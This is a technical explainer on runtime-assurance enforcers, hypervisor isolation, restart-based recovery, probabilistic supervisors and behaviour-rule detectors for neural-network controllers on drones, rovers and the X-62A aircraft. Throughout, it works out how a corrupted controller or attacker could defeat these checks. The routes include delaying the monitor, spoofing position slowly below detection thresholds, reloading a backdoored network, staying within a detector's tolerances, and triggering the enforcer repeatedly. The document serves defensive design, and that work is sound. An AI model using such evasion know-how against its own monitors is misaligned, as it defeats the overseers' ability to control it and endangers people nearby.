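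Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, explain why manipulated inputs and compromised hosts are hard to rule out. An image change that no person would notice, or a printed patch placed in the scene, can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Networks also tend to run on a full operating system such as Linux, with large third-party libraries whose programmers did not follow safety or security practices.

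### The containment argument

A designer who cannot keep attackers out of the learned controller can try to show that they could not use it to cause a particular harm, such as the drone flying over the road. The argument has five premises:

1. Every command to the actuators passes through the enforcer.
2. The attacker cannot alter the enforcer's code, memory or timing.
3. The enforcer's estimate of the machine's state is sound, meaning that the true state lies within the error limits that the enforcer assumes.
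4. A backup controller is available that can keep the machine in the permitted set from its present state.
5. The permitted set contains no state in which the harm occurs.

If all five are true, no output of the learned component can cause that harm. Let $\Omega$ be the permitted set and $H$ the set of harmful states. The first four premises give

$$x_k \in \Omega \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every sequence } u_{des,0},\, u_{des,1},\, \dots$$

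and the fifth gives $\Omega \cap H = \varnothing$. The designer doesn't need to know how the attacker got in, or whether there is one.

An attacker who wants the drone to fly over the road therefore has to make at least one premise false, and the designer needs a separate reason to believe each premise.

### Separating the enforcer from the network's computer

The first two premises are easiest to defend if the enforcer has its own computer, as NASA's Safeguard does. But a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption. The alternative is a *type-1 hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware, beneath any operating system. It divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own memory, processor cores and devices.

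Nesti and colleagues built two systems this way with a commercial hypervisor called CLARE. In both, a "rich" virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux, and a "safe" one runs the monitor and the backup controller. Only the safe machine can access the motors, so the rich machine can only propose commands.

Their first system balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. The safe machine has one of the four processor cores and a small real-time operating system. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor takes the angles and speeds $x$ and computes an index,

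$$x^{T} P x.$$

The team chose the matrix $P$ so that the backup controller should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, which prevents chattering. The monitor also checks that fresh commands keep arriving, in case the network stalls. In one test, a strong push sent the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control. The backup recovered it, and the network then resumed control.

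The monitor checks whether the present state is recoverable, but a bad command could make the next state unrecoverable. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left the prediction out because time was short and their recovery region was a cautious estimate, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is reassuring about a network that errs by accident, but less so about one controlled by an attacker, who could search for a command that makes the next state unrecoverable.

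The second system is a wheeled rover that drives along a 20-metre corridor course with two bends. The safe machine controls the lidar and motors and has no internet access, while the rich machine has the camera and an internet connection. The backup limits the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s when it is closer, and in the closest zone it stops the rover until an operator approves a restart. The team tested the forward zones by commanding the rover to drive towards a wall at nearly its top speed of about 3 m/s. They also threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, which triggered a stop within one lidar cycle of 100 milliseconds.

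To simulate an attack, they used the rich machine's connection to double the network's output, which raised its highest speed command from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved but reached the end without a safety stop. The backup limited its speed in the bends and once on the straight. They concede that doubling the output "might not be a proper cyber-attack". Nobody tried to break out of the rich machine, so the experiment did not test the second premise.

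The team kept the side zones small because the corridor is only two metres wide, and justified this partly on the grounds that the network couldn't command more than 1 m/s. A safety margin shouldn't depend on a limit inside the component that the attacker controls, and the simulated attack removed this one. The rover coped at 2 m/s, but it can drive at 3 m/s.

The value of the isolation depends on the software the designer still has to trust. On the pendulum, that software was a hypervisor and a small operating system. On the rover, it also included a reduced Linux and ROS 2, a large robotics framework that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The study does not cover the details of CLARE's security mechanisms, and some team members declare equity or stock in the company behind CLARE.

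Formal proof can strengthen the isolation. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues, in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, cite seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose source code has a proof of correctness. They warn that such proofs relate one model of the software to another, so engineers still need evidence about the program that runs on the actual processor.

An attacker might also replace the enforcer's software through a maintenance laptop. Mertoguno and colleagues recommend allowing software updates to the enforcer only in a separate maintenance mode and requiring more than one form of authentication. Nobody would then be able to rewrite the drone's enforcer in flight.

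### A correct command at the wrong time

*Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020) describes how to protect an enforcer in stages. A bug or an attack elsewhere in the computer can overwrite even a verified enforcer. Memory protection prevents this, but untrusted software can still delay the enforcer by occupying the processor.

An attacker can defeat the drone's enforcer by delaying it for half a second. Suppose the drone is 40 metres from the fence and travelling at 20 m/s when the enforcer should brake. If the attacker accelerates the drone at 5 m/s² during the delay, it covers 10.6 metres and reaches 22.5 m/s. It then needs 50.6 metres to stop, so it ends up 21 metres beyond the fence.

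The institute's answer is *mixed-trust computing*, which splits each control task in two. An ordinary part runs in an untrusted virtual machine and normally supplies the command. A trusted part runs inside a verified hypervisor, with a timer that the virtual machine cannot change. If the ordinary part has not finished in time, the trusted part sends a safe command itself. The designer has to check that

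$$R_{\text{ordinary}} \le D - R_{\text{trusted}},$$

where $D$ is the deadline and each $R$ is the longest time that part can take when nothing has failed. With a deadline of 100 milliseconds and 5 for the trusted part, the ordinary part must always finish within 95. Otherwise the timer will sometimes override a healthy controller.

The timing can be tight. The pendulum's control period is 4 milliseconds, and the longest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network and back took 3.98 milliseconds. These measurements don't prove that a round trip can't take longer.

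### Falsified sensor data

An isolated enforcer that acts on time will still enforce the wrong boundary if its position estimate is wrong. Without corrupting the network, an attacker with a radio transmitter can imitate navigation satellites and shift the drone's indicated position westwards, away from the fence, by 0.25 metres every second. This uses up the 2-metre margin for ordinary sensor error after 8 seconds. After two minutes the error is 30 metres, and a drone that starts braking from 20 m/s at an indicated 42 metres from the fence stops 28 metres beyond it.

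The main defence is to check each sensor against the others and against the machine's equations of motion. An estimator uses those equations to predict the next reading, and treats the sensor as faulty if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. A drone can then rely on its other sensors for a while, for example by using its accelerometers to estimate its position during a gap in satellite positioning.

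Mertoguno and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it hard to falsify readings from several kinds of sensor at once, because each kind measures a different quantity in a different way. A second copy of the same sensor helps less. For example, sound at the right frequency can make a drone's motion sensors resonate, and it would probably disturb both copies.

Slow falsification is harder to catch, because the detection threshold has to be higher than ordinary noise. If the check tolerates a disagreement of 0.3 m/s between the satellite receiver and the motion sensors, a drift of 0.25 m/s goes undetected. A laser measurement to a rock face at a known position would expose it. Without such a reference, the designer has to widen the safety margin by the largest position error an attacker could add undetected during the flight, which at this tolerance grows by up to 18 metres a minute.

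The rover's design has no defence of this kind. Nesti and colleagues say the rover would typically miss an obstacle only if the lidar malfunctioned or someone spoofed it. They recommend a separate fault detector for the sensors but did not build one.

### Restarting before the attacker can do damage

The backup controller has to be free of tampering when the machine needs it. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, achieve this without permanently isolating the controller. They accept that an attacker may take over the whole control computer, so they restart it before the attacker can do physical damage. This works because reloading the software from read-only memory removes the attacker for a short time, and the machine's inertia means that even an attacker with full control needs time to cause harm.

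Each cycle starts with a reboot, followed by a *secure execution interval* during which every outside connection stays off. In this interval, a safety controller steers the machine while another trusted program calculates how long the machine could survive under an attacker's control. The program then sets a separate hardware timer to this time, and the timer accepts only one setting per cycle. The connections and the main controller then start. An attacker may get in again, but cannot stop the timer from forcing the next reboot.

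Let $\delta_r$ be the time until the restart and $T_r$ the time the reboot takes. $\text{Reach}_{\le t}(x, UC)$ is the set of all states that an untrusted controller could bring about from state $x$ within time $t$, and $S$ is the constraint set. The first condition for a safe restart time is

$$\text{Reach}_{\le \delta_r + T_r}(x, UC) \subseteq S.$$

The other two conditions require the safety controller, starting from the state in which the attacker leaves the machine, to keep the machine within its constraints and bring it to a recoverable state within a fixed time.

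A drone is hovering $s$ metres from the fence when an attacker accelerates it towards the fence at 5 m/s² for $t$ seconds. The safety controller then brakes at the same rate. Each phase covers $2.5t^2$ metres, so the drone stays inside the fence if $5t^2 \le s$. The last column assumes a one-second reboot.

| Distance from fence | Longest time under attack | Restart must begin within |
|---|---|---|
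| 80 m | 4 s | 3 s |
| 20 m | 2 s | 1 s |
| 5 m | 1 s | no safe time |

In the last case, the secure interval continues and the safety controller moves the drone away from the fence first.

Avoiding the ground sets a tighter limit. If the attacker cuts the motors at a height of 80 metres and the safety controller can later slow the fall at 5 m/s², that controller must take over within about 2.3 seconds. The restart must then begin within 1.3 seconds, so the drone would spend much of its flight rebooting. Abdi and colleagues say that the overhead is negligible for slow processes such as heating and higher for unstable machines such as aircraft. Their prototypes controlled a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom and a simulated warehouse temperature system. *Securing Real-Time Internet-of-Things* (2017) illustrates the same cycle with a drone that an attacker steers towards a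 forbidden zone until the timer restarts it.

Abdi and colleagues exclude attacks that jam the sensors and assume that the stored software contains no malicious component. If the stored network has a hidden trigger, every reboot reloads it, and the network would respond to the tarpaulins again. The time limit would still restrict what the network could do, provided the network never runs during the secure interval.

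An intruder can also return through the same software flaw. Mertoguno and colleagues describe a related method, YOLO ("You Only Live Once"), that changes the software's internal layout at every restart so that the same intrusion is less likely to work again.

Another method they describe, BFT++, runs several differently compiled copies of the controller. An input that hijacks one copy will probably crash another, and the crash serves as the alarm. A protected copy receives every message $D$ cycles late, so the harmful message is still in its queue when the alarm comes, and the system deletes it. This works if

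$$T_{crash} \le D\,T_{sc} \le T_d - T_r,$$

where $T_{crash}$ is the time from attack to crash, $T_{sc}$ the length of a control cycle, $T_d$ the longest loss of control the machine tolerates and $T_r$ the recovery time. With cycles of 10 milliseconds, a tolerance of 200 and a recovery time of 120, the queue can hold up to eight messages, and a crash must show within 80 milliseconds.

BFT++ protects against a hijacked computer but not against corrupted weights. Every copy of the controller would contain the same weights, so they would all compute the same wrong command without crashing.

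### Safe-visor: a guarantee under unbounded noise

The quarry calculations assume a limit on the wind. Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, deal with random disturbances that have no upper limit. In their running example, one car follows another, and the gap $d$ after the next time step is

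$$d' = d + 0.15\,(v_l - v_f) - 0.03\,u + 0.006\,\varsigma.$$

Here $v_l$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the leading and following cars, $u$ is the following car's input and $\varsigma$ is a random number from a normal distribution. Since $\varsigma$ can occasionally be very large, no controller can be certain to keep the gap, so the guarantee is a probability of obeying the rule over a finite period.

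The architecture has two trusted parts. A *safety advisor* always has a command ready that maximises the probability of obeying the rule. A *supervisor* checks each command from the unverified controller in light of what has happened so far, and substitutes the advisor's command if the proposed one breaks the supervisor's safety conditions. The rules are automata, so they can depend on past events, as the clearance rule for the blasting area does.

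Zhong and colleagues compute the probabilities using a finite model of the continuous system, and account for the difference between the two. An earlier version of Safe-visor did not account for this difference, so its guarantee could only be checked by experiment. The computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so they use a simplified model to reduce it. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the architecture to systems with a second, non-cooperative player and applies it to a physical test-bed.

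The guarantee does not depend on how the controller was trained, so it also covers a corrupted one, as long as the attacker cannot influence or foresee the noise. But an attacker can raise the risk to the permitted maximum. If the designer accepts a 1 per cent chance of a violation per flight, a faulty network that seldom goes near the limit may stay far below that figure, while a corrupted network could push the chance towards 1 per cent on every flight.

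*Safety Architectures towards Reliable Learning-based Controllers in CPS*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes Safe-visor as a "last line of defence" that protects the machine's integrity but not its confidentiality. An intruder may therefore still be able to watch what the machine does.

### Harm within the permitted set

Even if the drone's enforcer is perfect and the drone never crosses the fence, a corrupted network can still make it dive at 20 m/s at a quarry worker a hundred metres from any boundary. The network can also make the drone photograph the houses across the road and transmit the pictures, or fly neat strips everywhere except over the cracked rock face that the survey was meant to find. The enforcer would not intervene in any of these cases, because the fifth premise covers only the harm that the designer had in mind.

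Further rules can exclude some of these harms. A minimum distance from people would prevent the dive, but enforcing it requires a detector that finds every person. A minimum height of 30 metres over the working area requires only an altitude sensor and a terrain map. Mertoguno and colleagues suggest dividing operations into modes, each with a list of permitted actions. A ship could then drop its anchor in port but not while steaming at more than 5 knots. A drone in survey mode might be forbidden to descend below 30 metres or to send pictures to anyone but the site office.

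No practical limit on motor commands would ensure an accurate survey. The operator can compare the photographs with the planned coverage after the flight, but this won't reveal whether the compromised computer has altered them.

### Detecting broken behaviour rules

Intrusion detection can watch for misbehaviour that an enforcer's constraints do not cover. Sharma, You and colleagues (2019), in *BRIoT*, describe a detector that checks an armed drone against 13 rules. The drone must fly its specified route, for example, send data only to its designated ground station, and use minimum thrust while it circles. Each rule becomes a test with a yes-or-no answer, such as

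$$|\text{location} - \text{planned location}| > \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the permitted deviation. The 13 tests have $2^{13}$ = 8,192 possible combinations of answers, and only the one with no violations counts as safe. Another device nearby runs the tests, and a statistical step then judges whether the deviations amount to misbehaviour.

A computer simulation compared BRIoT with an older detector, BRUIDS. BRIoT had two settings for its error terms, called localized and non-localized.

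| | BRUIDS | BRIoT, localized | BRIoT, non-localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour detected | 77.1% | 86.3% | 97.8% |
| Misbehaviour missed | 22.9% | 13.7% | 2.2% |
| False alarms | 5.9% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Even the best false-alarm rate, 4 per cent, is high for continuous use. The simulation made a new judgement about the drone every 100 seconds. If the 4 per cent applies independently to each judgement, a healthy drone has a 77 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in an hour. If one judgement in a thousand concerns a corrupted drone, only about one alarm in 42 is genuine. Such an alarm can prompt an operator to look more closely, but it would be a poor reason to shut a drone down automatically.

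The rates are also uncertain. The simulation left out communication delays and realistic noise. The non-localized setting has the best figures in the comparison, but Sharma and colleagues found that it performed worse in other parts of their evaluation.

They argue that a malicious drone can escape detection only if it never breaks a rule, and that it then does the mission no harm. The argument holds only if the list of rules is complete and the permitted deviations are small enough. With a $\Delta$ of 5 metres, the quarry drone could fly one strip 4 metres too far west and the next 4 metres too far east without breaking a rule. This would widen the gap between the strips by 8 metres, perhaps enough to hide the cracks.

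### Stopping the mission by provoking the enforcer

An attacker can also use the enforcer against the mission. The corrupted network commands full speed towards the fence, and the enforcer correctly stops the drone just inside it. Suppose a latched switch then makes the drone hover for 60 seconds before returning control to the network. The network steers the drone towards the fence again and triggers the switch almost at once. On a 25-minute battery, this happens about 25 times, and the drone photographs almost nothing. Without the latch, the network can hold the drone against the boundary until the battery runs low.

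The recovery methods have a similar weakness. Mertoguno and colleagues warn that an attacker may trigger recovery repeatedly to keep a system out of service. Their remedy is a filter called a *shim*, which blocks inputs that have already caused a crash. However, a new input that exploits another flaw would still trigger a recovery.

For the drone, the designer could count interventions and exclude the network after the third. A conventional controller could then fly the remaining strips from stored coordinates. The survey would continue, but the attacker would still have removed what the network added, such as a closer look at unusual rock. Accidental faults can stop a mission in much the same way.

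If the drone were carrying blood to a hospital, stopping it would be harmful. The containment argument could cover that harm only if the permitted set excluded late arrival. Hovering at the fence keeps the drone safe but would make it late, so the backup would have to be able to complete the delivery.

### Random faults and adaptive attackers

Repeated trials with random faults can estimate how often a defence fails under such faults, but not how well it resists an attacker who studies it and changes tactics after each failure. If one command sequence in a million defeats a monitor, a thousand random trials will probably miss it, while an attacker with a model of the machine may calculate it directly.

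Most tests of these defences used faults or attacks that the researchers chose themselves.

| Defence | Test | Opponent who could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, pendulum | a strong push | no |
| Hypervisor, rover | a thrown box, doubled network output | no |
| Restart-based recovery | emulated attacks on the control unit | none reported |
| BRIoT | simulated drones with varied parameters | no |
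| BFT++ | a hackathon sponsored by the US Navy | yes |

Mertoguno and colleagues report that BFT++ withstood the Hack The Machine hackathon. This is the only test in the table against live opponents, and the people reporting the result worked on the method. The strength of this evidence depends on how many teams took part, how long they had and what access they started with. In the RoboGuard experiments on language-driven robots, more unsafe plans got through when the attacker could see the guard's internal state.

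Tests with bad commands are also the least necessary for the containment argument, because the proof already covers every command. Doubling the rover's output mainly confirmed that the speed limits worked. An adaptive test would reveal more about the argument's premises. Testers would try to break out of the rich virtual machine, delay the monitor, shift the lidar readings slowly, or find a harmful manoeuvre that the speed limits allow.

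## Tests on real aircraft, and what certification accepts

Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, since December 2022. Because the aircraft carries people, testing it is more dangerous than throwing a cardboard box at a rover, which risks only the rover. The aircraft's makers and operators call these controllers *agents*.

### The X-62A and its safety trips

The US Air Force Test Pilot School had used the aircraft for decades to imitate other aircraft and try out new flight controls. Experimental controls are sometimes unsafe, so the aircraft already had an enforcer. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's system of *safety trips*, first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. The system works as a Simplex switch. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, automatically stabilises the aircraft and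 then gives control to a safety pilot on board.

The school added computing power for machine learning in 2022 and left the trips unchanged. The first agents came partly from Air Combat Evolution, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2019 with dogfighting as its test problem. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator (DARPA, 2023). AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flight tests with agents on the real aircraft in the first half of December 2022.

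By September 2023 an agent was dogfighting a human-flown F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The official account is *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first and then nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

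### Why the software could change so quickly

Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Before the aircraft flies again, engineers normally have to work out what each change could do, but they can't trace the effect of individual weights in a retrained network.

The trips let the team avoid most of that work. The case for safety rested on the limits, the trip system and the safety pilot, so the team could replace the agent overnight without reviewing that case again. Changing a limit or the trip software would have required a new review. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that leaving the trips alone was "hugely important". He said every test flight was classed as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. In Prince's *The AI Test Force*, the school's commandant, James Valpiani, says the aircraft can carry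 very immature software, which may perform poorly, without really endangering the crew.

There were other protections besides the trips. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a proposed formation flight under neural network control, on either the X-62A or a Learjet. Experiments on both aircraft stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can physically handle, so a safety pilot has room to recover if the aircraft leaves that range. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test range, and the team plans and simulates every scenario beforehand. The paper describes the scope of its analysis as a subset of what an operational system would need.

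An uncrewed aircraft would need a different backup, because nobody on board can take over after a trip. The agents are also moving to other airframes. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. The long record of trips comes from the X-62A, so it is evidence for the converted jets' safety only if they have an equivalent system tested on their own hardware.

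### A pilot attacks the limits

A trip ends the experiment, so an aircraft that relies on trips can't fly for long near its limits. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler enforcer, Guardrails, on the X-62A. It mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, whereas the automatic ground collision avoidance on F-16s takes over completely.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. If $x_\theta$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup, $h$ the margin to the nearest limit, and $h_b$ a measure that is zero or more once the manoeuvre has ended safely, the margin that counts is

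$$h_I = \min\Big\{h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(x_\theta)\Big\}.$$

The command to the aircraft is then

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the pilot commands a roll towards a geofence at 20 degrees a second, and the backup would roll away at 10. With a margin of 0.7, $\lambda$ is about 0.5 and the aircraft still rolls towards the fence, at about 5 degrees a second. With a margin of 0.2, $\lambda$ is 0.82 and the aircraft rolls away at nearly 5 degrees a second. At zero margin, the backup has full control. The calculation needs no optimisation solver, which helps with a model of eight variables.

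The backup is a level 180-degree turn. At speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, such a turn has radius and load factor (the g-force on the pilot)

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}, \qquad N = \frac{1}{\cos\phi}.$$

At 200 m/s, a 75-degree bank gives a turn radius of about 1.1 km and a load of 3.9 g. If the operator permits only 2 g, the bank can't exceed 60 degrees and the radius grows to about 2.4 km. A stricter g limit therefore makes the aircraft turn away from the fence much earlier.

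In September 2024 Guardrails flew 14 test points over five flights, and in several of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and it did not cross the geofence even though the pilot repeatedly tried to roll across it. In the last test, which combined the geofence, the floor and the g limits, the pilot spent ten minutes trying to break them.

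The g limits held less strictly. Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the load follows the command with a simple lag and never overshoots, so limiting the command also limits the load, but the real aircraft did overshoot. Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 points succeeded. They also discuss these small violations and say an extra margin or a better model of the actuators could remove them.

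The same model treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air and leaves out changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. No limit in force prohibited this, so the enforcer could uphold every limit while the aircraft slowed. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent such losses. Near the floor, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup worked against each other. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

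Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a supervisor for AI controllers too, but a person supplied every unsafe command in these flights. The theorem covers any reasonably regular command, but only in the model. The flights show how the real aircraft responds to manual stick commands, whereas a corrupted agent could look for rapid command sequences that exploit differences between the model and the aircraft. Fourteen independent trials without a breach would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about one in five. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops safety software of this kind.

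### HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS

Earlier X-62A agents generally chased targets using simulated sensor data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors, contested conditions and non-cooperative adversaries among the things the aircraft's tests had not included.

HAVE HEAT, flown in April 2026, added a real sensor. An infrared pod tracked a live T-38 jet, and an agent used the pod's data to steer the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. The sensor data were classified. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* notes that all such test flights carry a human safety pilot.

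HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month, is more directly relevant to hard constraints. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, it included an agent from an outside supplier and tests of "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. Such rules could enforce limits on area and time like those Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons.

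It is unclear whether the rules ever had to restrain the outside agent. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that the Air Force integrated the agent to evaluate the rules, but the official account lists the integration and the evaluation as separate items. If DefenseScoop is right, the test was useful, because there is little evidence that an enforcer is independent if it works only with agents its designers know. Neither account connects the new rules with Guardrails.

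| X-62A tests | In the public accounts | Missing from them |
|---|---|---|
| Dogfights, to September 2023 | 21 flights in the programme; pilots never used the safety switch in a dogfight | how often automatic trips fired |
| Guardrails, September 2024 | 14 test points, with recorded commands and responses | exact backup controller; any flight with an AI agent |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | number of attempts, trips and pilot takeovers |
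| HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | integration of an outside agent; a test of safety rules | whether the agent flew; the rules, the limits and the results |

The 27 intercepts are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The agent may be fairly reliable under these conditions if it made 27 attempts, but if it made 40, it failed on about a third of them. The aircraft's next radar and further agents will add tasks to which neither success rate applies. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes one of these agents, which is designed to evade missiles.

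### Taxiing with a badly trained network

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme worked on less dramatic tasks and published more of its designs. In one task, a Boeing neural network estimated an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line from camera images and used the estimate to steer. Fremont and four co-authors (2020) ran an automated search in a flight simulator, found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line, and used what they learned to retrain the network.

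*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an enforcer for this network. Three monitors separately estimate the distance from the centre line, using satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft would come to rest. The designers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software satisfies them.

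The slow command exists because an aircraft stopped on a runway is itself a hazard. Suppose the aircraft is heading 5 degrees off the centre line and brakes at 2 m/s². From 10 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts another 2.2 metres sideways. From 5 m/s it drifts only about half a metre, so the manager can let the slowed aircraft keep rolling while the network recovers or a monitor gets a better position estimate.

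To provoke errors, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. Another network, trained on afternoon images, ran at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no failure rates and doesn't say whether these runs used a real aircraft. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the demonstration used a learning component with a simulated defect. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing did show a learned taxi system on a real Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames centre, in a separate project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

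### Avoiding another aircraft

A second Boeing network planned routes around other aircraft. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, trained it for 100 million steps, about three years of simulated flying. They deliberately limited the simulated aircraft to turning at 3 degrees a second. The real Caravan can turn at 5, so it should be able to fly any turn the network plans.

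The network outputs 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which the existing autopilot follows. This suits an enforcer well because a monitor can check more than six minutes of intended flight before the aircraft starts to turn. The quarry drone's enforcer, by contrast, receives one acceleration command at a time.

The network kept its aircraft at a safe distance and returned it to its route in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most failures began with the aircraft already too close together for any good escape. The simulations assumed perfect knowledge of the other aircraft, which flew on without reacting. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a safety layer on top. They flew the network on a Caravan in Washington State in 2021 and left the flight data for a separate paper.

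Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents a demonstration of that layer with a test aircraft and a target aircraft. The layer predicts the paths of both, assesses the network's plan and one from a conventional planner, and selects which to fly. The demonstration included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network, which tests the layer better than a competent network would. Cofer does not report the number of encounters or interventions.

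Cofer and two colleagues also analysed the network with Marabou, a program that checks properties of neural networks mathematically. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Flight tests could have found this fault only if they had included that kind of encounter.

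### What ASTM F3269 and the certification rules ask

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires evidence that a program meets its requirements and contains no unintended functions. Part of that evidence comes from checking that tests exercise all of the code. A neural network's code consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, so a test on one image can exercise nearly every line but reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other images. Individual weights also don't correspond to requirements. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) states that the methods available at the time could not certify learned components.

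ASTM F3269, a standard practice first issued in 2017, offers a way round this for unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", a term Cofer applies to learned components. It specifies a Simplex-style arrangement of monitors, a switch and a safe alternative. The evidence of correctness then has to cover these parts, and the complex function may still behave unexpectedly.

Monitors can check whether a network's input resembles its training data, whether its internal activity looks unusual, or whether its output breaks a stated bound. They can also check the aircraft itself, for instance its position on the runway. This last check matters most if an attacker may have altered the network, because it doesn't rely on information from the network.

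Cofer says the standard aims to let an operator keep improving the complex function without recertifying the vehicle, provided the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees that the monitors and architecture are sufficient. That aim would also suit the X-62A team. It was still a goal in 2020, and a standard alone doesn't oblige the FAA to accept a particular aircraft. Cofer also asks whether the designer can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing this seems possible, though it took three monitors, a selector and a manager to supervise one steering network.

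The other route is to gather evidence about the network itself. In May 2023, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was drafting a process for this called AS6983. Developers would define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify the trained model before implementing it. Verification would cover new inputs between the training examples, small disturbances, and inputs near the edge of the operating conditions. EASA had issued guidance for comment that February, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them.

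On that basis Cofer proposed starting with two extreme cases. A network whose failure has only minor consequences could be accepted as a black box if it was tested against its requirements. A small network with a few numerical inputs could perform even the most critical functions if mathematical analysis or very dense testing ruled out unintended behaviour. Large vision networks fell outside both groups. These were working positions from 2023, and an applicant in late 2026 has to follow the texts that regulators and the committee have issued since.

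### What a safe flight record is evidence of

When a test flight ends safely, the agent may have flown well, or a trip or the pilot may have rescued it. An accident requires all of them to fail:

$$P(\text{accident}) = p_{\text{agent}} \times p_{\text{trip}} \times p_{\text{pilot}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{agent}}$ is the chance per flight that the agent puts the aircraft on course for an accident, $p_{\text{trip}}$ the chance that the trips then miss it, and $p_{\text{pilot}}$ the chance that the pilot then fails to recover. If a poor agent does this on one flight in five, the trips miss one such case in 1,000, and the pilot fails to recover in one in ten of those, the result is one accident in 50,000 flights. Over 21 flights, this agent has a 99.96 per cent chance of having no accidents, compared with 100 per cent for a flawless agent, so a clean record barely helps to distinguish them.

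A log of trips could help distinguish the poor agent from a good one, because the poor agent would have less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without a trip. Pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights, but this doesn't show whether any trips fired, because they act automatically. The log would also provide evidence about the enforcer, since the flights did not test any trip that never fired.

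Testing in cleared airspace also makes errors look less serious than they would be elsewhere. An aircraft that sinks through an 18,700-foot test floor breaks a constraint but still has kilometres of air beneath it. The same error on a landing approach could kill everyone on board, so the log should record how far the aircraft passed each limit and what it might have hit outside the test range.

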